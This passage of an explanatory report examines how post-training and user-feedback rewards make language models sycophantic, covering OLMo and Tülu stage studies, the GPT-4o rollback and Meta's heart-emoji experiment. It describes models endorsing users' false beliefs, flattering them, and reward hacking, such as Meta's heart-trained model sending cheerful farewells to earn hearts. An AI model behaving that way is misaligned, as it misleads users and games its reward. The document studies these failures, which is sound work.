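| Tülu 3 (8B) | Names a wrong answer | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | No alternative | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | Names a wrong answer | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |

During RLVR, Tülu 3 became slightly better at resisting a plain objection and somewhat worse at resisting a named alternative. OLMo 3 changed in the opposite direction on both. The average rate over all 17 objections rose by 0.5 points for Tülu 3 and 0.1 points for OLMo 3, both within the margin of error.

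Yao and colleagues' results for the plain objection agree on Tülu 3's earlier stages. Its SFT checkpoint gave way most at every level of firmness, and DPO made it give way less. OLMo 2's rate of giving way rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage. OLMo 2 therefore became more deferential while training on checkable rewards, even though its firmness also increased during that stage. Tülu 3's firmness stayed the same from DPO to the final model, so a change in firmness probably doesn't explain its small improvement on plain objections.

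Training on checkable rewards could make a model more deferential even though those rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion. One possible reason is that some checkable tasks reward a model for following instructions to the letter, and "correct yourself" is an instruction. Another is that training adjusts parameters that every behaviour shares, so deference may change as a side effect. Neither study tests these explanations.

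As these developers applied it, RLVR did not undo the deference that earlier stages had produced, which counts against the hope that practice on checkable problems will make a model less deferential in general. But each recipe was run only once, and the margins of error cover only the choice of questions, not how much the result would vary if the institute repeated the final stage with a different random seed. Nor did anyone train the DPO checkpoint for equally long on something else, so the change can't confidently be attributed to the checkable rewards. And because RLVR always came after preference training, these models can't show how deferential a model trained on checkable rewards alone, like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, would be. A better experiment would start several RLVR runs from one checkpoint, vary their length, and test the model at intervals.

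The effects of the earlier stages also vary between models. In OLMo 3, DPO caused the largest increase in giving way to plain objections. In OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues found the largest change at SFT, where the rate of switching to the answer suggested by a cue rose from 5.3% to 57.7%. The models that Yang and colleagues studied also changed most at SFT. Which stage does the most damage seems to depend on the developer's data.

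### How preference training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a mathematical condition under which preference training makes a model more sycophantic. The analysis covers prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divides the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. The formula from the example of the flattering maths reply applies again, with the exponential written as exp(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's reward and *β* is the optimisation pressure, which rises as the KL penalty weakens.

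Let *p* be the starting probability that the model endorses the belief. Let *A* be the average of exp(*βr*) over endorsing replies and *C* the average over correcting replies, with each reply weighted by its starting probability. After training, the probability of endorsing the belief is

*pA* / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*)

This is greater than *p* exactly when *A* is greater than *C*. Under light pressure, exp(*βr*) is close to 1 + *βr*, so sycophancy increases if endorsing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under heavy pressure, the highest-scoring replies dominate the averages, and the result can reverse.

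In an invented example, a model endorses the user's mistake 20% of the time. Every correcting reply has a reward of 0.5. Of the endorsing replies, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% are charming enough to get a reward of 3, so their average is 0.3. With *β* at 0.1, training slightly reduces endorsement, to 19.8%. With *β* at 1, endorsement rises to 31%, because training makes the charming replies much more common. A developer who checked only the average rewards would have expected endorsement to fall.

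The size of the change also depends on *p*. If the model almost never endorses the mistake to begin with, training has few such replies to make more likely.

To see how often real reward models meet the light-pressure condition, the researchers wrote prompts containing a user's mistake and generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the chosen reply sycophantic more often on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement, and less often on the others. Preference training can therefore push a model in either direction. On most of these prompts the reward favoured correcting the user, which may partly explain why DPO made Tülu 3 less deferential.

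The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that would prevent amplification. Whenever *A* is larger than *C*, log(*A*/*C*)/*β* is subtracted from the reward of every endorsing reply. In the invented example with *β* at 1, a penalty of 0.57 would return endorsement to 20%. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

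With a checkable reward, a response that endorses a user's false belief should fail the check. If it scores well anyway, the paper treats that as a fault in how the check was specified. The expected failure is the best theoretical reason to think RLVR will reduce sycophancy, but it applies only when the prompt includes the user's false belief and the reward checks the answer. Ordinary maths problems don't include a mistaken user, so their reward neither favours nor penalises agreeing with one.

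### Sycophancy without any users

OLMo 3 shows that a model can become more sycophantic even when its preference data doesn't visibly favour agreement. Its DPO data contains about 260,000 pairs of replies. For nearly half, the developers took the preferred reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected reply from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, assuming the larger model's would be better. For a similar number, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn pairs.

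Blank and colleagues used another language model to look for agreement in these pairs. By its labels, 5.9% of preferred replies and 6.4% of rejected replies endorsed the user's view. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred reply just 10.6% of the time. A reward that favoured agreement would have produced the opposite pattern. Yet DPO more than doubled the rate at which OLMo 3 gave way to plain objections.

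The researchers traced the increase to the models that wrote the replies. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred replies, gave way to plain objections 13.6% of the time, while Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, did so only 0.6% of the time. DPO trains a model to be more like the source of the preferred replies and less like the source of the rejected ones, and the tendency to give way carried over even though the replies were about other things. When the researchers trained 15 models on data from different pairs of source models, the ratio between the two sources' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the new models' rates. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred, the trained model gave way only 0.6% of the time, but its accuracy on general knowledge also fell from about 58% to 39%, so swapping the labels isn't a usable remedy.

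The method also raised Tülu 3's rate. After DPO on the original data, which consisted of pairs judged by GPT, the rate was 7%. When Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with new replies to the same prompts, generated by the two Qwen3 models, it was 27%. In OLMo 3, filtering out the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the behavior had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

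No user rated any of OLMo 3's pairs, so a user-feedback loop can't have caused this increase. To show that a loop exists, researchers would have to follow users over time and find that changes in those users' reactions influenced a later model.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests a reason why live users might be worse judges than hired annotators. People may favour replies that match their own beliefs, and a user rating her own conversation holds any misconception she brought to it, while an annotator may not. The paper conjectures, but doesn't test, that preference training will produce more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. If the conjecture is right, replacing annotators with users' thumbs-ups would increase sycophancy even before any user had changed her mind.

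### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, are the models trained most heavily on checkable rewards. Some evidence suggests that they resist pressure from users better. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) tested 17 models in longer conversations, recording how many turns each model took to give in and how often it changed its position. Larger models and models optimised for reasoning resisted better, while alignment tuning made sycophancy worse.

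According to De Marez and colleagues, the same paper found no clear effect of post-training in the three open model families where it compared base and tuned versions. The two summaries conflict on alignment tuning, but not on the result for reasoning.

That result gives some support to the optimistic view, although it doesn't isolate the effect of checkable rewards. A reasoning model may resist an objection because of what it learned during RLVR, or because it works through the question again before replying. Developers may also have trained it on different conversations. Testing one model with its reasoning switched on and off would help separate the first two explanations.

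The stage-by-stage studies can't settle this because their main tests didn't let the models reason before answering. Blank and colleagues told their models to reply with only a concise answer and limited the second reply to 10 tokens (short pieces of text). Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. Gupta and colleagues required a single-letter answer, but they mention a pilot in which models reasoned first. With single-letter answers, they found patterns of internal activity that predicted when a cue would change the answer. The patterns in the pilot were much weaker and mostly unrelated to those. RLVR trains a model to reason its way to an answer, so any resistance it builds might appear only when the model is allowed to reason.

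The models were also small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters in all the stage comparisons. Yao and colleagues ran base and released versions of models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that post-training still made them much firmer and that claims pushed them about as hard. But the study had no separate DPO and RLVR checkpoints for those larger models. The conversations were also short, with a single objection after the first answer, whereas a real user can keep arguing.

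Most importantly, every question had a known answer. Checkable rewards have the best chance of helping with factual questions, which are very different from a user asking whether to lend her brother money and hoping to hear yes. Blank and colleagues cite earlier research that found models represent agreement and flattery separately. A model could therefore learn to stand by its factual answers and still praise users for whatever they decide to do.

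## ChatGPT's use of user ratings, from the GPT-4o rollback onward

OLMo 3 became more deferential although no user had rated any of its training data. User ratings were, however, part of the training reward for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the default model for ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. OpenAI decided to release the update because of users' reactions in an A/B test. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days, then explained in two posts what had gone wrong.

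### The April 2025 update

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In GPT-4o's first year, the company had released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. The reinforcement learning stage used several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave), and whether users liked it. Engineers often tested many small changes separately and then combined them in one model.

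The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not identify the primary signal or publish the weights of its reward signals, so outsiders can't tell whether checkable rewards, model graders or paid annotators had been limiting sycophancy.

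OpenAI called this an "early assessment". It said only that each change "may have played a part", and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. A few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That post also said OpenAI used thumbs-ups to teach its models in general, so the April signal may have extended an existing use of ratings.

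Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose, as an invented example, that correcting a user's mistake earns a total reward 0.3 points higher than flattering her, and that each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.12. An engineer who tests any one change finds that the correction still leads by 0.18, but with all three, the flattery leads by 0.06. If the two replies start out equally likely and the KL strength is 0.05, as in the earlier example of the maths reply, training with any single change makes the correction about 37 times as likely as the flattery. Training with all three makes the flattery about three times as likely as the correction.

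OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* listed better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

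Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

That previous version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included GG. The company kept GG anyway because going back further would have meant losing its gains in maths, science and coding. Progress on checkable tasks can therefore help to keep a sycophantic model in use, because a company can't easily separate a model's coding ability from its tone.

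### How an A/B test shapes a model

Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety tests, and had experienced staff try the model and judge how it felt to use. It then ran a small A/B test and looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good and the users liked the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI said it launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and called this the wrong decision.

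According to the New York Times investigation, engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred responses from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it.

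The employees were also more definite than OpenAI about the training, saying the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But even if the reward had included no user ratings, OpenAI could still have picked a flattering version based on the A/B test.

Even if OpenAI had trained every candidate model only on maths and code that a program could check, the candidates would still differ in tone, because their data mixtures and the random choices made during training would differ. Users in the A/B test would react to those differences in tone.

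A rough calculation suggests how much selecting for approval can increase flattery. If the approval ratings of five candidates vary at random around an average, the highest will be, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above it. If approval and flattery have a correlation of 0.5 across candidates, the winner will be about 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate, which may be too little to notice. But if each new set of candidates starts from the last winner and varies as much as before, the increase over five updates is about 2.9 standard deviations. These assumptions favor a large effect, since real companies don't choose on approval alone. If the correlation were negative, each winner would be less flattering than the average candidate.

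OpenAI had relied on users' preferences in this way before. In August 2024, it released a GPT-4o update because experiments and comments showed that users tended to prefer it. The company admitted in its release notes that it couldn't say exactly how the responses differed.

Users' preferences also affect reasoning models. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster responses, and it reduced the time slightly again in February "based on testing". Thinking time is a product setting, so these changes didn't require retraining. Some evidence suggests that working through a question again helps a reasoning model withstand a user's objection. If so, users' preference for speed could weaken that protection, though OpenAI reported no such effect.

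An A/B test favors versions that do well on whatever the company measures. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But people also return to things they depend on. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a higher return rate is poor evidence that a version is good for its users.

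Average ratings can also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 100,000 would include about 70 such users, and their conversations would barely affect the average rating.

### Side-by-side choices and Altman's memo

In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that user choices had been central to GPT-4o well before the April update. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) described a dispute inside OpenAI between people who put ChatGPT's popularity first and researchers pursuing more capable models. Low (2025) reposted the article at length on his blog as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

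ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. According to the Journal, it did this millions of times a day, and OpenAI used the choices to train GPT-4o. Unnamed people involved in the training said the company called this LUPO internally, short for "local user preference optimization". One person described training a language model to have the same preferences as users and then using it to "max out the score". That model is a reward model trained on live users' choices, and the method is similar in principle to Meta's later use of emoji reactions.

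People who worked on GPT-4o also told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet one of these versions did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously in LM Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Another person who worked on the model recalled a "wow" increase in daily active users. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

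If these accounts are right, user choices made the model more popular without making it noticeably better at science, which supports the pessimistic view that approval has the most effect where answers can't be checked. The accounts don't show that the user signals damaged the model's reasoning, the way the helpfulness reward damaged DeepSeek-R1's competitive programming. They also don't show how much of the popularity came from flattery, since a clearer or faster answer can also win a side-by-side comparison.

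OpenAI was developing reasoning models over the same period and released a preview of the first, o1, in September 2024. It continued to rely on user choices to update GPT-4o. The company could therefore increase both its use of checkable rewards and its exposure to users, because the two applied to different products. Reasoning models were slower and cost more to run, and GPT-4o was better suited to the everyday tasks people mostly wanted help with, such as drafting an email.

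Altman returned to user signals after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena in November 2025. In a memo, he declared a "code red" and told employees to delay other projects and concentrate on ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own unnamed sources. The Journal quoted his instruction to improve the model through "better use of user signals". He gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example of the goal. He also wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and facts about the user.

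"Better use" could mean filtering out ratings that reward flattery, so the memo doesn't prove that OpenAI went back to its April training method. The Journal reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing so it can make ChatGPT warmer without making it "overly agreeable". OpenAI didn't publish measurements that would let outsiders judge that balance.

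### Users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users objected to the colder tone. One told Altman in a Reddit discussion that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Platformer reported that the company had cut off access to GPT-4o immediately, and OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model. But OpenAI also acknowledged that these subscribers preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement of GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT that this feedback "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", which had revised personalities and let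 users choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, although business customers could use it inside custom assistants until 3 April. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure understates its appeal, because since August GPT-4o had been available only to paying customers, who had to select it from a menu. Some of the remaining users were deeply attached to it. Fortune (2026) quoted one who wrote on X, about a chatbot saying "I love you", that "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

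This history has all three links of a user-feedback loop, at least loosely. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on what users liked, and some users became attached to it. Their reaction to losing it influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and people who had used GPT-4o then used those models.

The weak point is the first link, the claim that GPT-4o changed what people wanted. To show this, researchers would need to know what the same people wanted before they used it. Some may always have preferred a warm assistant and found one in GPT-4o. The phrase "grown to appreciate" suggests that this user's feelings developed over time, but one comment can't show how common that was. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users, which would be about 1.2 million out of 800 million, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimate doesn't cover how they felt before.

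The feedback also went through managers, who read complaints and decided what to build. They could try to keep the assistant's warmth while removing its flattery, a distinction that maximising ratings would not have required. They could also add a setting, so that a user who picks "Friendly" gets a warmer assistant without changing the default for anyone else. The setting does less to protect someone who increasingly wants reassurance, since she can keep choosing more of it.

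### User feedback in the 2026 models

OpenAI continued to revise ChatGPT's tone in 2026, not always in the same direction. In January it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in February more "measured and grounded". OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, and that benchmarks don't always reveal problems in these areas. Two weeks after that release, OpenAI reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" at the ends of replies. An engagement metric might favour such phrases because they invite another message, but OpenAI didn't explain where they came from.

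By August, OpenAI was tuning a model separately for conversation. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a version "tuned for how you use ChatGPT" that offers a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". People using Work and Codex, which handle longer professional and programming tasks, kept the existing version. OpenAI did the same in October, when GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took over ordinary chats while the models behind Work and Codex stayed as they were, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

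Separate chat models could keep the effects of user approval away from coding and professional work. They could also let those effects become stronger in chat, where people ask for personal advice, because engineers would no longer have to worry about making the model worse at code. The outcome depends on how OpenAI trains the chat versions, but none of the 2026 announcements discloses how much weight user ratings have in the reward or whether the thumbs signal from April 2025 is still in use. "User feedback" could mean ratings in a training run, the results of an A/B test or complaints that a manager read. A company can also train a persona without users' ratings, as OpenAI did with its "Nerdy" personality.

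Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reported that OpenAI updated GPT-6 on 29 October 2026 to give shorter answers with less "excessively flattering" language. The update covered the free and low-cost plans, while subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans would notice it only after using up their GPT-6 allowance and switching to a fallback model. Earlier that month, OpenAI had removed most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec. Under the new text, the model should adapt its tone to each person's preferences, so a user who likes praise may still get plenty of it.

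### Would the new checks catch the next problem?

Defenders of OpenAI's approach can point out that the company noticed the April problem within three days and reversed it within five. It also promised to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (made-up facts) as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. These evaluations are valuable because their standard can stay the same while users' tastes change. If people come to expect more praise, they will give higher ratings to answers that praise them, but a fixed set of test conversations will still show when the model agrees with false claims.

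Later models seem better. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI said GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Outside OpenAI, a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results count against any claim that training on user feedback must make each model more sycophantic than the last.

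The quick rollback is weaker evidence because the problem with HH was unusually easy to notice. HH changed ChatGPT's manner abruptly, and people could compare it with the version they had used a few days earlier. OpenAI returned to GG, which had been in use for about a month without causing a similar outcry. Most users who had distressing or delusional conversations during the following months were not using HH. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but neither those cases nor the lawsuits over GPT-4o establish how much the model contributed.

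OpenAI also relied partly on users to notice the problem. If a model gradually changed what people wanted, fewer of them would complain, because they would like the result. Users also don't always complain about too much flattery. Their protests helped remove a sycophantic model in April, but other protests brought GPT-4o back in August.

A blocking test also leaves room for selection among the models that pass. If the test rejects the two most sycophantic of five trained candidates, users' reactions can still decide between the other three. The winner may be the one that flatters most within the limit, or one that encourages dependence in a way the test doesn't measure. The test's protection therefore depends on where OpenAI sets the limit and what the test conversations cover. Long conversations are especially important to include, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could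 "degrade" in them.

Another of OpenAI's remedies may strengthen the incentive to influence users. After the rollback, the company planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting and using feedback. This should help with flattery that pleases users at first but later annoys them. But a longer horizon also rewards the model for changes in what users want, as with Bob's later ratings in Carroll and colleagues' conspiracy theory example. A company that measures satisfaction over months would need a way to distinguish users who are better off from those who have become easier to satisfy.

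Commercial pressure makes it harder to keep a strict limit. In October 2025, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

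## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes an experiment on Meta AI, Meta's assistant, and reports how much weight user feedback had in training, which OpenAI did not publish for GPT-4o. Meta's researchers trained three versions that differed only in how strongly the reward favoured replies likely to receive a heart emoji, then tested all three on live users. Versions trained with more weight on hearts received more of them, and the most visible change in the assistant was its tone.

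### From a heart to a reward

A Meta AI user can press and hold on a reply and choose a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers read through replies with hearts and found mostly encouraging messages, warm endings to conversations, and factual answers that seemed correct.

They then trained a classifier on a million examples to predict hearts. Each example contained a reply, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and a label for whether the user had left a heart. Because hearts are rare in ordinary traffic, the researchers raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. On later conversations, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, which means it would score a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time.

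A heart is harder to learn from than a side-by-side choice because the user has seen only one reply and may be reacting to something the assistant said earlier. To see how much this matters, the researchers took a public set of paired comparisons and removed one reply from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining replies was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred replies. But the labels came from people who had compared two replies, so real hearts are probably noisier.

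The classifier became one of three reward models. The other two, trained on paid annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers started with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For each prompt, they generated four replies, picked the one with the highest reward, and trained the assistant towards it. They repeated this for about 10,000 steps, with a KL penalty. They compared heart weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

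None of these rewards is checkable, so the experiment can show where a user signal has an effect, but not whether adding maths and coding checks would limit that effect. Each reward model also had its own set of prompts, much as in DeepSeek-R1's final stage, so replies to the heart prompts earned no reward for being accurate or safe.

### The live test

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the live results with scores from separate tests.

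| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain in hearts is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller gain is under 1% to about 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user can leave many hearts.

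Meta's researchers describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% for the lower weight and 16% for the higher one. Percentages are hard to interpret here because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. Differences mean more. A reward model of this type implies that people prefer one reply to another with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−difference in score))

If the reported scores keep their original scale, a typical difference of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the version without heart training about 52% of the time, and a difference of 0.25 means about 56%, which is a noticeable but modest loss.

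Training on hearts also conflicted with safety, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate. Unsafe replies still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts. The rise was no bigger when hearts were given more weight, so it is harder to be confident that hearts caused it.

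The reward hacking was visible in the model's use of the word "bye". People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes answered gibberish with a cheerful farewell, turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Because the reward was for an immediate heart, a model could earn one by saying goodbye early, even though one might expect training on user approval to prolong conversations.

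However, goodbyes account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by 2.1 percentage points between the first and last versions. If those replies were twice as likely as other replies to receive a heart, they would raise the total by about 2%. Farewells that don't use the word would add something, but not enough to explain most of the increase.

### Where the signal acted

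Tone seems the most likely reason users gave the new replies more hearts. A sentiment classifier rated these replies as more positive, and the researchers noticed that they were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Average length changed by no more than 2%, so users weren't simply rewarding longer answers. In one comparison, a user tells the assistant they are having a bad day. The baseline reply offers support and asks what is on the user's mind. The reply that scored higher for hearts drops that question, adds that tough times are temporary, and offers a list of resources.

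Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The researchers' heart classifier was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and they thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

Meta's experiment is the clearest direct evidence that approval from users has its strongest effect on persona and emotional conversation, because Meta changed one weight, kept the rest of the training the same and assigned users at random. OpenAI's April 2025 update, by contrast, combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

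The breakdown by use is weaker evidence than it appears, because it counts hearts rather than changes in the replies. If the assistant became equally bubbly everywhere, people chatting for company might reward that while people asking for a recipe ignored it, and the figures would look the same. The figures show where users respond most to the trained assistant, but its behaviour may have changed just as much elsewhere. Averages could also hide different treatment of a few susceptible users, a possibility researchers have tested with simulated users.

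A reward that acts on tone can still affect accuracy. If the classifier can't distinguish a true reply from a false one, it will score the false one higher when it is warmer. In the earlier example of the flattering maths reply, the answer key suppressed flattery that made an answer wrong, but the heart prompts had no answer key. The fall in helpfulness also suggests that replies got worse in ways other than tone, since the annotator data behind that score covered reasoning and instruction following as well as conversation.

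### Hearts as a release test

The heart classifier could also be used to forecast changes in hearts without training the assistant on them. The researchers took ten earlier versions of the assistant, none directly optimised for hearts, and used the classifier to score their replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had recorded when it tested those versions on live users. With only ten versions, a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.80 to 0.99 for the true correlation, but even 0.80 would make the classifier useful for forecasting.

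For the two versions trained on hearts, the classifier's average score rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. These gaps are within the margin of error, but reward hacking would also make the score rise more than actual hearts.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* recommends using the classifier to stop Meta from releasing any model that would reduce hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. It warns that the classifier alone would give too much weight to positive tone. Even with the other checks, a version that happened to be more effusive would raise the number of hearts its successors had to match, so a later version that toned down the praise could fail. The earlier GPT-4o that OpenAI returned to might well have failed a test like this.

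Hearts appealed to Meta partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to come back. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7% lower odds for thumbs-downs. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but someone who already liked chatbots might both leave hearts and return.

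The effect is also small at realistic rates. If the share refers to messages, the 28% gain in the live test raised it by 0.028 percentage points. Under the same relationship, that increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. Hearts may help identify the people who will come back, but these figures give little reason to think that earning more hearts would bring many others back.

### Do users represent themselves better than annotators?

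Meta's researchers wanted to train on users' reactions because RLHF relies on annotators' preferences instead. Annotators follow a company's guidelines and judge conversations they have no stake in, while users have other goals and values. The researchers argue that an assistant trained on annotators' preferences satisfies what researchers think people want, so its answers could be too formal, too cautious or beside the point. They treat a heart as a practical stand-in for satisfaction that comes from users themselves, not as a measure of it.

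*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that users' needs change over time, while an annotated dataset stays fixed. Users also explain what went wrong. In WildChat, a dataset of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, about 27% of user messages tried a request again with some feedback, and only about 1% were praise. The researchers had a model use this feedback to rewrite its unsatisfactory replies, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out which step of a maths solution was wrong without giving the answer. Training on the resulting corrections raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

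How much a user signal rewards charm depends partly on what the user has to do to send it. A heart gives almost no information about the content of a reply. A follow-up message, such as a request for more detail, does give some, so its effect doesn't have to be mainly on tone.

The claim that hearts represent users is harder to defend, because only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, and hearts cluster in emotional conversations. When Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer what 5,000 WildChat users wanted, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, friendly one. Those people were using a different product, perhaps more often for work. Still, if a few people's hearts make an assistant bubblier for everyone, it could suit most users poorly.

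The strongest argument for training on users' feedback is that it keeps up with their changing preferences. This also makes a feedback loop possible, because their ratings would reflect any change in preferences that the assistant had caused.

### One round of training, then fifteen generations

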